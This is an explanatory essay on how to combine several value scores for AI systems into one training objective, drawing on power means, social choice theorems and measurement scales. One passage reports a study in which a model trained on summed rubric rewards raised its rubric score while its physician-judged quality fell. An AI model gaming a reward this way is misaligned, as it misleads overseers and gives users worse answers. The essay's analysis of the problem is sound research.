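# Combining several value scores into one objective: which axioms lead to which mean

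## Scores, aggregation rules and the family of means

An aggregation rule is a function that turns a list of scores into one number or one ranking. Schools use one when they average a pupil's marks. The United Nations uses one in its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income into a single figure for each country. AI developers need such rules because people judge a system's behaviour on several criteria, such as honesty, while the usual methods of training or selecting a system work with a single number. A score is the number an outcome receives on one criterion, and the objective is the single number that developers train or choose an agent to maximise.

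The aggregation rule matters even when the scores stay the same. Until 2010 the Human Development Index took the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) of its three components. It now takes the geometric mean, the cube root of their product. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* identifies this as the revision that most affected the trade-offs in the index. The arithmetic mean treated the components as perfect substitutes, so a country could offset any loss on the life-expectancy component with an equal gain on the income component, no matter how short its people's lives had become. Offsetting a low score on one criterion with a high score on another is called compensation.

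Compensation can also change what a language model learns. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied training in which a judge model checks each answer against a rubric, a written checklist of criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of the criteria met. On medical questions, this training raised a small model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Under a sum, a reminder to stay hydrated can earn as much as the right decision about an emergency, and it is far easier to produce. The researchers then grouped the criteria without rewording them, so that a group counted only when all its criteria were met. This recovered only about a third of the loss, but the recovery cannot be due to the wording of the criteria. A language model did the judging on both measures, which is a limitation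 of the study.

Often nobody has deliberately chosen the rule. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes a sum or average as the default for rubric rewards, and Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, find the same habit in benchmarks that rank models on several metrics. A developer who adds up scores because adding is simple has still fixed a rate at which harmlessness trades against helpfulness. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models offers heuristics rather than a formula for weighing helpfulness against other values, but a judge who reads guidance of that kind and then gives each answer one overall grade is still applying an unwritten rule.

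### Criteria and people

A list of scores can contain one evaluator's ratings of an answer on several criteria, or the ratings of several people. The formulas are the same in both cases. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions, was developed for voters, but it applies to criteria with almost no change in notation.

Gordienko and colleagues treat metrics as voters and language models as candidates. They ranked three models on a set of formal-logic questions by accuracy, speed and brevity. GPT-4 ranked above Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4 on two, so majority rule produces a cycle. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects they searched. Condorcet described the same paradox for human voters in 1785. Kenneth Arrow later proved that, with three or more options,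 no method of combining bare rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions all at once.

Arrow requires the method to handle every possible combination of rankings, which may not be a reasonable condition when the rankings come from criteria instead of voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* reports the philosopher Susan Hurley's objection that a voter might rank the same options in any order, but a moral criterion can rank them only one way. The objection seems sound for a small, fixed set of options, but it is weaker for a language model, which keeps producing new answers. Honesty may rank any two given answers in only one way, but among so many answers nearly every combination of scores will occur.

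The larger difference between combining people's scores and combining scores on criteria is in what justifies the rule. Treating people equally has an obvious moral basis, since no person's verdict should count for more merely because of whose it is. Giving honesty and helpfulness equal weight assumes that they matter equally, which is a factual claim and may be false. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) uses weights to represent the relative sizes of groups in a population, which one can count, but there is no similar way to count how important honesty is. Preferring even scores to uneven ones is a matter of fairness when the scores belong to people, but not when they belong to criteria. A designer who wants balance among criteria needs some other reason, such as that helpfulness is worth little in an answer that does serious harm.

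When the scores come from different people, the choice of aggregation rule is openly political. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that equal weighting, weighting by population, consensus and maximising the lowest score reflect different normative priorities, and that accurately recording the disagreement does not settle which to use. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) shows that in group recommendation, the same individual ratings support different joint choices under different established rules. A developer can also make the choice implicitly, by fitting one reward model to the answers of annotators who disagree. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the result as a collective preference, "implicitly fixing tradeoffs among competing values".

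The two cases are not fully separate, because one person can also have conflicting priorities. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model an individual who holds several priorities, each with its own authority. Such a person may have no settled answer to whether a runaway trolley should spare their own mother or a thousand strangers. A weighted sum always gives an answer, which is convenient for training, but the objective can then contain a firm exchange rate between priorities even when the person had none.

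### The means

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the scores of one option on $n$ criteria, all positive, and let $w_1, \dots, w_n$ be positive weights that sum to 1. A weight is a fixed number that sets how much a criterion counts. The weighted arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are

$$A = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad G = \prod_i x_i^{w_i}, \qquad H = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i / x_i}.$$

With equal weights each $w_i$ is $1/n$, and $A$ is the ordinary average. The minimum is simply the lowest score. All four belong to one family, the power means, which a single number $p$ indexes:

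$$M_p = \left( \sum_i w_i x_i^p \right)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean and $p = -1$ the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, but its limit there is the geometric mean. For $p$ near zero, $x_i^p$ is close to $1 + p \ln x_i$, so the sum is close to $1 + p \sum_i w_i \ln x_i$, and raising that to the power $1/p$ gives $\exp\left(\sum_i w_i \ln x_i\right)$ in the limit. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the lowest score dominates the sum, and the mean approaches the minimum score, which does not depend on the weights. At $p = -10$, for example, a score of 0.1 contributes ten billion to the sum before weighting, while a score of 0.9 contributes about 3.

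Scores of zero need a convention when $p \le 0$, because the formulas then divide by zero or take the logarithm of zero. Cousins adds a small amount to every score and takes the limit as that amount goes to zero. A single zero score then makes every power mean with $p \le 0$ zero, including the geometric and harmonic means, whatever the other scores are.

For any fixed list of unequal scores, $M_p$ rises as $p$ rises, so weak scores pull the combined score down further when $p$ is lower. The power means belong to a wider class, the quasi-arithmetic means, which apply the same increasing function to each score, average the results, and apply the inverse function to the average.

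### Three answers

Suppose a judge scores three answers to the same question from 0 to 1 on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, all weighted equally. Answer A might be a full and truthful reply to a question that deserved more caution, B might be middling in every respect, and C might fall somewhere in between.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
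|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.633** | 0.433 | 0.245 | 0.100 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 | **0.600** | **0.600** | **0.600** |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.617 | 0.581 | 0.542 | 0.350 |

The arithmetic mean ranks A first, then C, then B. The geometric mean reverses this order, and the harmonic mean and the minimum give the same reversed order with wider gaps. B is a useful reference point because its scores are all equal, so it gets 0.6 under every rule, while A and C fall from above 0.6 to below it as $p$ decreases.

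C never comes first in the table because the table includes only the well-known means, and none of them has $p$ in the range where C wins, roughly 0.52 to 0.87. A wins above that range and B wins below it, so a modest change in $p$ is enough to change the winner. At $p = 0.75$, for example, the results are 0.608 for C, 0.600 for B and 0.592 for A.

Changing the weights can have a similar effect. If the arithmetic mean's weight on harmlessness rises from one third to three eighths, with helpfulness and honesty still weighted equally, all three answers tie at 0.6. Any further increase makes B the winner. A designer who doesn't want A to win can therefore change either the mean or the weights. The two methods agree on these three answers but can differ on others. With the heavier weight, perfect scores on the other values can still compensate for a zero on harmlessness, though less than they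 do under equal weights. The geometric mean rules this out because a zero on any value makes the combined score zero.

### Four axioms

Examples alone can't settle which rule to use, because one can always invent another three answers that favor a different rule. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, recommends choosing a rule by the properties it satisfies, and insists that any use of a particular rule be justified. Four properties, or axioms, matter most in this choice.

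**Monotonicity** requires that raising one score and lowering none never lowers the result; the strict form requires the result to rise. If the honesty of C rises from 0.7 to 0.8, its arithmetic mean rises from 0.617 to 0.650 and its geometric mean from 0.581 to 0.607, but its minimum stays at 0.35. So the minimum is monotone but not strictly monotone, and an agent that maximises it gains nothing from improving any score except the lowest. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) criticises the minimum for this. It also criticises the arithmetic mean for giving the same result to balanced and unbalanced lists with the same total, such as (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.9, 0). Fairness directly supports this second objection when the scores belong to several parties who each want a good outcome, as in that paper, but applying it to criteria requires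 the separate argument about balance. The geometric mean can fail strict monotonicity only when some score is zero, because it then stays at zero whatever happens to the others. Cousins therefore requires strictness only where no score is zero.

**Symmetry** means that swapping the scores of two criteria does not change the result. Swapping helpfulness and harmlessness in A gives (0.1, 0.9, 0.9), an answer that is honest and safe but nearly useless. Every power mean with equal weights gives this answer the same value as A. Anyone who thinks a dangerous answer is worse than a useless one has to give up symmetry, usually by using unequal weights.

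An aggregation rule is **homogeneous** if multiplying all scores by the same positive number multiplies the result by that number. Halving every score of C lowers its arithmetic mean from 0.617 to 0.308 and its geometric mean from 0.581 to 0.290. The plain product of the three scores is not homogeneous, because halving them divides the product by eight. Halving every option's scores still leaves the product's ranking of the options unchanged, which is often all a designer needs.

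**Separability** requires that criteria on which two options score the same do not affect how the options are ranked. If two answers score (0.9, 0.5, $h$) and (0.6, 0.6, $h$), where $h$ is their shared harmlessness score, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means all rank the first answer higher for every positive $h$. The median, which is the middle of the three scores, violates separability because its ranking depends on $h$. At $h = 0.3$ the medians are 0.5 and 0.6, so the second answer wins, but at $h = 0.9$ they are 0.9 and 0.6, so the first wins. The minimum also violates separability, since the answers tie at $h = 0.3$ but the second wins at $h = 0.9$.

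Separability is probably the most powerful of the four axioms, though it looks the most innocuous. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) seeks a measure of one person's power across many possible goals. There, a version of separability, together with symmetry, continuity and strict monotonicity, implies that the measure is a transformed sum. Cousins adds homogeneity and the convention that a list of ones has the value one, which leaves only the power means with finite $p$. The minimum fails two of the axioms and is only a limit of that family.

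### The order of the decisions

A designer cannot start by picking $p$, because the answers to some earlier questions rule out whole classes of means. The questions come in roughly this order.

1. What do the scores measure? If 0.6 for honesty and 0.6 for harmlessness are only places in two unrelated orders, there is nothing to average.
2. Can each criterion be judged without looking at the others? Separability assumes so, and a designer who thinks honesty counts for less in a dangerous answer may have to reject it.
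3. Which further axioms are acceptable? These narrow the family, sometimes to a single mean.
4. What exchange rates follow? The exchange rate is how much of one score the rule will give up for a small gain in another, and for most means it differs between A and B.
5. How should uncertainty enter? If an answer may turn out like A or like B, averaging the scores over the two possibilities before combining them can give a different result from combining them first.
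6. How will training use the number? A rule that ranks finished answers sensibly may still give a learning system a poor signal for improving them.
7. Who can game it? The people who supply the scores may misreport them, and an agent under strong optimisation will look for whichever score is cheapest to raise.

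## Which means the measurement scales allow

Answers A, B and C received scores between 0 and 1 on all three criteria, but a shared range does not make the scores comparable. A judge could record the same opinions about harmlessness on a scale from 0 to 2, or from 1 to 2. If changing the scale changes which answer wins, the ranking depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

The judge's freedom depends on the type of scale. On an **ordinal** scale, only the order of the numbers carries information, so any increasing transformation gives an equally good scale. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) mentions patients' reports of their own health, which researchers commonly code as 5 for excellent, 4 for very good, 3 for good, 2 for fair and 1 for poor. Coding excellent as 10 and leaving the rest alone would be just as valid. Suppose two answers are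 graded this way on two criteria, and one gets excellent and poor, for a total of 6, while the other gets very good and good, for a total of 7. If excellent is coded as 10, the totals become 11 and 7, so the order reverses although no grade has changed.

An **interval** scale also shows how large differences are, but its unit and zero point are arbitrary, so we can replace $x$ by $ax + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$. Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, use different units and zero points for temperature. A **ratio** scale, such as one for mass or length, has an arbitrary unit but a true zero, so we can replace $x$ only by $ax$ with $a$ positive.

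*Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) calls a statement meaningful if its truth or falsity survives every permitted change of scale. The statement that 80 degrees Fahrenheit is twice 40 fails this test, because in Celsius the temperatures are 26.67 and 4.44. By the same test, comparing two arithmetic means is meaningful on an interval or ratio scale but meaningless on an ordinal one. The result for interval and ratio scales applies only when all the numbers share one scale, like readings from several thermometers. Helpfulness and harmlessness have separate scales, and a judge can change one without changing the other.

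The table shows what happens to the three answers when only the harmlessness scores change.

| Rule | Harmlessness scores | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | as given | 0.633 | 0.600 | 0.617 | A, C, B |
| Arithmetic | doubled | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.733 | B, C, A |
| Arithmetic | plus 1 | 0.967 | 0.933 | 0.950 | A, C, B |
| Geometric | as given | 0.433 | 0.600 | 0.581 | B, C, A |
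| Geometric | doubled | 0.545 | 0.756 | 0.732 | B, C, A |
| Geometric | plus 1 | 0.962 | 0.832 | 0.911 | A, C, B |

Doubling the harmlessness scores reverses the arithmetic ranking, because it adds 0.2 to B's mean and only 0.033 to A's. It multiplies every geometric mean by the cube root of 2, so the geometric ranking does not change. Adding 1 to the harmlessness scores instead raises every arithmetic mean by 1/3, which leaves the arithmetic ranking unchanged. But it reverses the geometric ranking, because it multiplies A's harmlessness score by 11 and B's by less than 3. The ranking by minimum changes in both cases, with C first after the doubling and A first after the addition.

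### The main results

Social choice theorists turned this kind of test into axioms in the 1970s, building on a framework by the economist Amartya Sen. An invariance axiom lists the changes of scale that must not change the ranking of options. The longer the list, the less information the scores carry and the fewer rules satisfy the axiom. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) surveys the results for individuals, but one can read "criterion" for "person" throughout.

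The results concern complete and transitive rankings that compare options only by their lists of scores. Two conditions recur. *Weak Pareto* requires that an option with a higher score on every criterion ranks higher. *Continuity* rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. If options arbitrarily close to $x$ rank at least as high as $y$, then so does $x$, and if they rank no higher than $y$, then neither does $x$.

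| Changes that must not affect the ranking | Permitted scores | Further conditions | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate shift of zero for each criterion | any real numbers | weak Pareto, continuity | weighted sum |
| A separate change of unit for each criterion | positive only | strict monotonicity, continuity | product with fixed positive exponents |
| A separate change of unit for each criterion | any real numbers | weak Pareto, continuity | one criterion alone |
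| Separate changes of unit and zero for each criterion | any real numbers | weak Pareto | one criterion overrides the rest |
| Any increasing transformation, the same for all criteria | any real numbers | strict monotonicity, symmetry, separability, minimal equity | leximin |

Leximin ranks options by their lowest score, breaks ties by the next lowest, and so on. Minimal equity excludes only leximax, which does the same starting from the highest score.

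### Free zero points lead to a sum

Suppose the zero point on each criterion is arbitrary, but the units are comparable, so that we know how a point of honesty relates to a point of harmlessness. Adding a constant to both options' scores on a criterion then cannot affect their ranking, so only the differences between their scores matter. A minus B is (0.3, 0.3, −0.5), and A ranks above B exactly when that list of differences ranks above (0, 0, 0), which represents no change. The whole rule is therefore determined by which lists of differences are at least as good as no change.

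Let $S$ be the set of those lists. If $s$ and $t$ are in $S$, then so is $s + t$, because adding $t$ to both sides of "$s$ is at least as good as 0" gives "$s + t$ is at least as good as $t$", and $t$ is at least as good as 0. So $S$ contains every whole-number multiple of $s$. It also contains every fraction of $s$, since if half of $s$ were worse than no change, two halves would be worse as well. By continuity, it contains all other positive multiples of $s$. $S$ therefore contains every mixture of its members, so it is convex.

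By weak Pareto, $S$ contains every list of positive differences and no list of negative ones. A standard theorem about convex sets then gives a flat plane through the origin with all of $S$ on one side, so there are weights $\lambda_i$, not all zero, with

$$\sum_i \lambda_i s_i \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in } S.$$

The weights cannot be negative, because $S$ contains all the positive lists. It remains to show that $S$ contains every list on its side of the plane. If the weighted sum of $s$ is positive, that of $-s$ is negative, so $-s$ is outside $S$ and is worse than no change. Adding $s$ to both sides shows that $s$ is better than no change, so $s$ is in $S$. By continuity, $S$ also contains the plane. $S$ is therefore a half-space, and the rule ranks options by a weighted sum. In the running example, weights of 5/16, 5/16 and 3/8 put the difference between A and B on the plane,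 which is why the two answers tied at those weights.

Strict monotonicity makes all the weights positive, and symmetry makes them equal. Symmetry also allows a shorter proof, which d'Aspremont and Gevers credit to John Milnor. B and an answer that scores (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) both total 1.8. By symmetry, we can sort each list in increasing order, giving (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.9). We can then shift the zero points by subtracting the smaller number in each position from both lists, which leaves (0.3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.3). These are identical once sorted, so the two answers must tie. The same steps work for any two options with equal totals.

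The assumption of a common unit is stronger than it may look. A judge might know only that A's loss on harmlessness, compared with B, is larger than its gain on helpfulness and larger than its gain on honesty. That doesn't settle whether the two gains together outweigh the loss. Here they do, by 0.6 to 0.5, but gains of 0.2 each would fit the same judgement and total only 0.4. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, proved a result about rules that use only the ranking of the differences between the two options being compared. If such a rule satisfies the Pareto condition and lets no single criterion dictate, it must add up two criteria with equal weight and ignore all the others. Other options can supply the missing information, because a judge can use them to work out how many small differences add up to a large one.

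### Free units lead to a product

Now suppose that zero is real on every criterion, all scores are positive, and the units have no known relation. The result follows from the one about sums by taking logarithms. Multiplying a score by $k$ adds $\ln k$ to its logarithm, so a free unit for the scores is a free zero point for their logarithms, which range over all real numbers. The rule must therefore rank options by $\sum_i \lambda_i \ln x_i$, or equivalently by

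$$\prod_i x_i^{\lambda_i}.$$

Rescaling the exponents to sum to 1 turns this rule into a weighted geometric mean without changing any ranking. Nash's solution to the bargaining problem has the same form, with gains over a status quo in place of scores. The exponents can differ unless the designer also accepts symmetry, so the freedom to choose each criterion's units independently determines the form of the rule but not how much each criterion counts.

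This result applies naturally to environmental indices, which Ebert and Welsch (2004) approached through social choice theory in *Meaningful environmental indices*. Suppose the air in one city contains 20 micrograms of sulphur dioxide and 1 milligram of carbon monoxide per cubic metre, and the air in another contains 10 micrograms and 5 milligrams. Adding the numbers gives 21 and 15, so the second city looks cleaner. With both pollutants in micrograms, the totals are 1,020 and 5,010, and the first city looks cleaner. The products are 20 and 50 in the original units and 20,000 and 50,000 in micrograms, so the first city looks cleaner either way. But a city with no sulphur dioxide would have a product of zero, the best possible result, however much carbon monoxide its air contained.

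Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, worked out which continuous rankings are possible when scores can be zero or negative. If scores may be zero but not negative, weak Pareto still leads to a product, but no continuous ranking satisfies strict monotonicity. The product fails because it stays at zero whenever one score is zero, even if the others rise. The case of two criteria shows why every other continuous rule fails too. For positive $a$ and $b$, separate changes of unit can turn $(a, 0)$ and $(0, b)$ into any other pair of that form, so all such pairs must compare in the same way. If $(a, 0)$ always won, letting $a$ shrink to zero would make $(0, 0)$ at least as good as $(0, b)$, which violates strict monotonicity. The same argument with the criteria exchanged shows that $(0, b)$ cannot always win. If the two always tied, $(1, 0)$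 and $(2, 0)$ would both tie with $(0, 1)$ and hence with each other, which strict monotonicity also forbids.

Allowing negative scores restricts the choice further. Two failures of −0.5 have the same product as two successes of 0.5, so the plain product no longer works as an objective. The only continuous rules left under weak Pareto are those in which one criterion decides everything. Weymark and Tsui proved this at length, and *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a simpler proof.

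With two criteria, changes of unit can turn any list with a positive first score and a negative second score into any other list with the same signs, so all these lists must be better than (0, 0) or all must be worse. The same holds for lists with a negative first score and a positive second score. Suppose that both groups are worse than (0, 0). Then (0, −1) is also worse than (0, 0), because some list in the first group scores higher on both criteria. Any $(-\delta, 0)$ with $\delta > 0$ is worse for the same reason, using the second group. By continuity, there are small positive numbers $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ such that (0, −1) is worse than $(-\delta, 0)$, which is worse than $(0, -\varepsilon)$. Multiplying the second criterion's scores by $\varepsilon$ turns "(0, −1) is worse than $(-\delta, 0)$" into "$(0, -\varepsilon)$ is worse than $(-\delta, 0)$", a contradiction. A parallel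 argument shows that the two groups cannot both be better than (0, 0). So one criterion alone determines which lists are better than (0, 0), and Nebel then extends this result to every other comparison.

Adding a constant to make negative scores positive before multiplying them means choosing a zero point, and the product depends on that choice. In the running example, adding anything above 0.3 to the harmlessness scores puts A ahead of B.

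### Free units and free zero points lead to dictatorship

If both the units and the zero points are arbitrary on every criterion, the results for sums and products conflict, and only one criterion can have a positive weight. Arbitrary zero points already require ranking options by a weighted sum, at least where the sums differ. If two criteria had positive weights and ranked a pair of options in opposite orders, stretching the unit of either criterion far enough would make its order prevail, so the overall ranking would depend on the choice of units.

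This result is the version of Arrow's theorem for scores that carry information about differences, whereas Arrow's own theorem starts from rankings alone. Roberts states the four conditions that cannot all hold once there are three or more options. First, the method must handle every combination of individual rankings. Second, how it ranks two options may depend only on how the individual rankings order those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*). Third, an option that ranks higher in every individual ranking must rank higher overall. Fourth, no individual ranking may dictate the result.

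Sen showed in 1970 that interval scores give no advantage over ordinal scores as long as each criterion keeps its own unit and zero. Interval scores show how far apart two options are as well as which is ahead, but a rule comparing two options can use only two numbers per criterion, and a change of unit and zero can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order. The size of a difference has meaning only when there is a third option to compare against, and independence rules out using one. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, therefore treat interval and ordinal scores as equivalent once independence is in place.

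Free units and zeros discard much of the information in the scores, as the running example shows. When A is compared with C, C with B, or A with B, the first answer scores higher on helpfulness and honesty but lower on harmlessness. These three comparisons are therefore indistinguishable, and the rule must resolve them all the same way. It must also treat an answer scoring (0.9, 0.9, 0.59) against B just as it treats A against B, even though that answer's harmlessness score is only 0.01 below B's.

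Dictatorship sounds less objectionable for criteria than for voters, because a designer may have a reason to let harmlessness override everything else. The theorem also allows a second criterion to break ties in the first, a third to break ties in the second, and so on. People propose such strict orders of priority for AI systems. But the priority is absolute, so if harmlessness comes first, a useless and dishonest answer that scores 0.6 on harmlessness beats the excellent one that scores 0.59. Requiring symmetry is even worse, since d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that a symmetric rule with free units and zeros must rank all options equally.

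Knowing that the criteria share a zero point doesn't help either if nobody knows where it is. We can multiply each criterion's scores by its own number $k_i$, add 1 to all of them, and divide each by $k_i$ again. Each step is allowed when the zero is shared but unknown, yet together they add $1/k_i$, a different amount for each criterion. In their 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers used this to prove that, when scores may be any real numbers, a common zero of unknown position gives no more information than completely free scales.

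### Comparable levels lead to leximin

Sometimes a judge can say that an answer is more honest than it is harmless, but not by how much. A rubric that uses the same grades for every criterion, such as "serious failure" or "acceptable", might support such comparisons. Any increasing transformation of the scores is then permitted, provided it is the same for every criterion.

Taking the square root of every score preserves the order of the scores but reverses the ranking by arithmetic mean. The means become 0.775 for B, 0.774 for C and 0.738 for A. Rankings by the minimum, median or maximum stay the same, because an increasing transformation never changes which score is lowest, middle or highest. According to Roberts, if score levels are comparable but differences are not, the rule always compares options by a single score from each, possibly chosen by its position in the order. Symmetry requires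 the rule to choose that score by position alone, and giving mild priority to the lower scores selects the minimum.

The minimum violates separability and strict monotonicity, but leximin satisfies both. An answer scoring (0.6, 0.9, 0.9) has the same minimum as B, but leximin ranks it higher because its next lowest score is better. d'Aspremont and Gevers showed in 1977 that leximin is the only rule that meets the conditions in the table. Their argument compares two options that differ on just two criteria, where one has the more even pair of scores, such as (0.5, 0.6) against (0.4, 0.9). A rule that uses only levels cannot take the size of a gain into account, because an increasing transformation can turn any four numbers into any other four in the same order. So if the more even pair wins once, it must win in every conflict of this shape, including (0.11, 0.12) against (0.10, 1.00).

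Fairness cannot justify such extreme priority for the worst score when the scores describe criteria. Leximin also violates continuity. An answer scoring (0.6, 1, 1) beats B, but lowering its first score by any amount makes it lose to B. So no continuous formula can reproduce the leximin ranking, which is awkward for anyone who needs a single number to train on.

A stronger assumption is that both levels and differences are comparable, so that all criteria share one unit and one zero, both arbitrary. For three or more criteria, d'Aspremont and Gevers report that strict monotonicity, separability, continuity and a weak form of symmetry again leave only weighted sums. Dropping separability allows other rules, including a family that scores each option by its lowest weighted average over a set of weightings. For example, a designer unsure whether harmlessness deserves a weight of one third or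 one half, with the rest split evenly among the other criteria, would get 0.5 for A, 0.55 for C and 0.6 for B. This family includes the arithmetic mean, for which the set contains a single weighting, and the minimum, for which it contains every weighting.

Even these rules cannot become stricter about imbalance as it grows. Roberts gives the example of a rule that treats (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. The rule must also treat (10, 10) and (6, 18) as equally good, because doubling the differences from 10 is only a change of unit and zero. But many designers would accept a small shortfall on one criterion in return for a gain on another, and refuse a large shortfall at the same rate of exchange.

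A designer who wants that behaviour from a harmonic mean, or from the power mean with $p = 0.75$ that made C the winner, must know where zero lies on every criterion and how the units compare. The ranking then only has to stay the same under a common change of unit. All the power means meet this condition, but so do many other rules, so choosing among them takes further axioms. Of the non-arithmetic means, only the geometric mean needs less, since it doesn't require the units to be comparable.

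### Anchoring the scores, and its price

Designers who lack comparable units often create them. For each criterion, they give the worst available option 0 and the best available option 1, and place the others in between:

$$\frac{x_i - \text{worst}_i}{\text{best}_i - \text{worst}_i}.$$

The result is the same whatever unit and zero the original scores had, so the designer can add the rescaled scores and avoid dictatorship. Arrow discussed this normalisation and credited it to Kaplan.

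The escape works by giving up the independence of irrelevant alternatives. With only A, B and C available, helpfulness and honesty run from 0.6 to 0.9 and harmlessness from 0.1 to 0.6. After rescaling, A becomes (1, 1, 0), B becomes (0, 0, 1) and C becomes (0.67, 0.33, 0.5). The averages are 0.667 for A, 0.500 for C and 0.333 for B. Nobody would choose an answer D that scores zero on everything, but adding it stretches all three ranges down to zero and reverses the order of the other answers. The averages become 0.778 for B, 0.750 for C and 0.722 for A. Arrow made this objection, and it also applies to rescaling by the mean and standard deviation of the available scores, including normalisation within a training batch.

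The obvious remedy is to anchor each criterion at the worst and best outcomes imaginable instead of the worst and best available. d'Aspremont and Gevers suggest that Arrow's objection is much weaker if a worst imaginable outcome always counts among the options. Fixed anchors make the ranking of A and B independent of D, but, at least with equal weights, they also imply that going from the worst imaginable honesty to the best matters as much as going from the worst imaginable harm to none. The designer had hoped to avoid this comparison. It may still be easier to make at the extremes than in the middle of the scale, and a designer who makes it openly can defend it.

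If the scores are only ordinal, one can use the Borda rule from voting theory, which replaces an option's score on each value with the number of options it beats on that value, then adds up those numbers. Roberts justifies the rule by arguing that someone who knows only the rankings has no reason to expect one step to be larger than another, so counting steps is a reasonable estimate of the missing differences. The estimate depends on which options are present, so the Borda rule also violates independence.

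### Real changes and changes of scale

All these theorems treat a change in the numbers as a change of scale, but the numbers could also double because everything had really become twice as good. Sen pointed out in 1977 that invariance axioms do not distinguish between the two cases, and Morreau and Weymark developed this point into an objection to the whole framework.

In Morreau and Weymark's example, option $x$ gives two people well-being of 40 and 70, and option $y$ gives both of them 50. An evaluator prefers $x$ for its larger total. Then everyone's well-being really halves, to (20, 35) under $x$ and (25, 25) under $y$. The evaluator now prefers $y$, because the worst-off person deserves priority once anyone falls below a certain level. Finally, someone halves the unit of measurement, and the numbers return to (40, 70) and (50, 50) although the people are as badly off as before. Since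 only the unit has changed, the evaluator should still prefer $y$. But the numbers are the same as when the evaluator preferred $x$, and a rule that depends only on the numbers must rank the options the same way both times. The framework therefore excludes a coherent view. Morreau and Weymark's remedy is to make the scales an input to the rule, so that each choice of scales has its own ranking of lists and a change of scale converts one ranking into another.

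Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, goes further and replaces the numbers with the values they represent. One can then state directly whether differences or levels are comparable, but these statements do not imply the invariance axioms. The axioms become claims about how a ranking should respond to real changes in value, so the arbitrariness of units does not support them. Nebel derives them from a more general principle that one can reasonably reject, while granting that satisfying it makes a theory better, other things being equal.

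The objection seems right, and it changes how a designer should read the first table in this section. Doubling the harmlessness scores reversed the arithmetic ranking only because the weights stayed the same. Halving the weight on harmlessness at the same time restores the original order. A weighted sum is therefore a reasonable rule for criteria with different units, as long as the weights are converted whenever the units change. The designer needs to know the units before choosing any weights, including equal ones.

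The product needs no conversion between scales, but this also makes it insensitive to some real changes in the scores. Suppose A, B and C go to a user who has said they intend to hurt someone, and every harmlessness score really halves. Any product with fixed exponents will still rank the three answers in the same order. A designer who thinks harmlessness should count for more when every available answer is dangerous has to reject the invariance axiom, and with it the argument for the product.

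The results still apply when nobody can say how the scales relate, which may be common when the criteria come from different sources. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, consider concepts whose dimensions have different types of scale. For example, a system's response time has a ratio scale, while a judge's verdict on its tact may be only ordinal. Treating every criterion as ordinal would waste information, and giving the ordinal criteria Borda scores would add information arbitrarily. An impossibility theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya appears to rule out any acceptable way of combining such criteria. Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem relies on the same overly strict idea of what measurement permits, but they do not propose their own rule and doubt that any single method would suit every concept.

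## Whether criteria can be judged separately

Once a designer knows how the scales relate, they must decide whether the trade-off between two criteria may depend on the score on a third. Separability requires that it does not. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives an everyday example in which this condition fails. A commuter with ten gallons of petrol would rather have a car than a bicycle, but with no petrol she would rather have the bicycle. Her preference between the two depends on the amount of petrol, even though that amount is the same whichever she chooses.

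### Running the test

A designer can test separability by choosing two answers with the same score on one criterion, such as (0.9, 0.6, $h$) and (0.6, 0.9, $h$), and deciding which is better before and after changing $h$ in both. If the ranking should change, separability fails. The designer should rank the answers by judgement, because using a formula would only test the formula.

Testing one criterion at a time is too weak because it only checks monotonicity, such as whether more honesty is better whatever the other scores are, and nearly everyone accepts that. The informative comparisons trade off two criteria against each other while a third stays fixed. Ten criteria have 1,022 groups to test, counting every group that leaves at least one criterion out.

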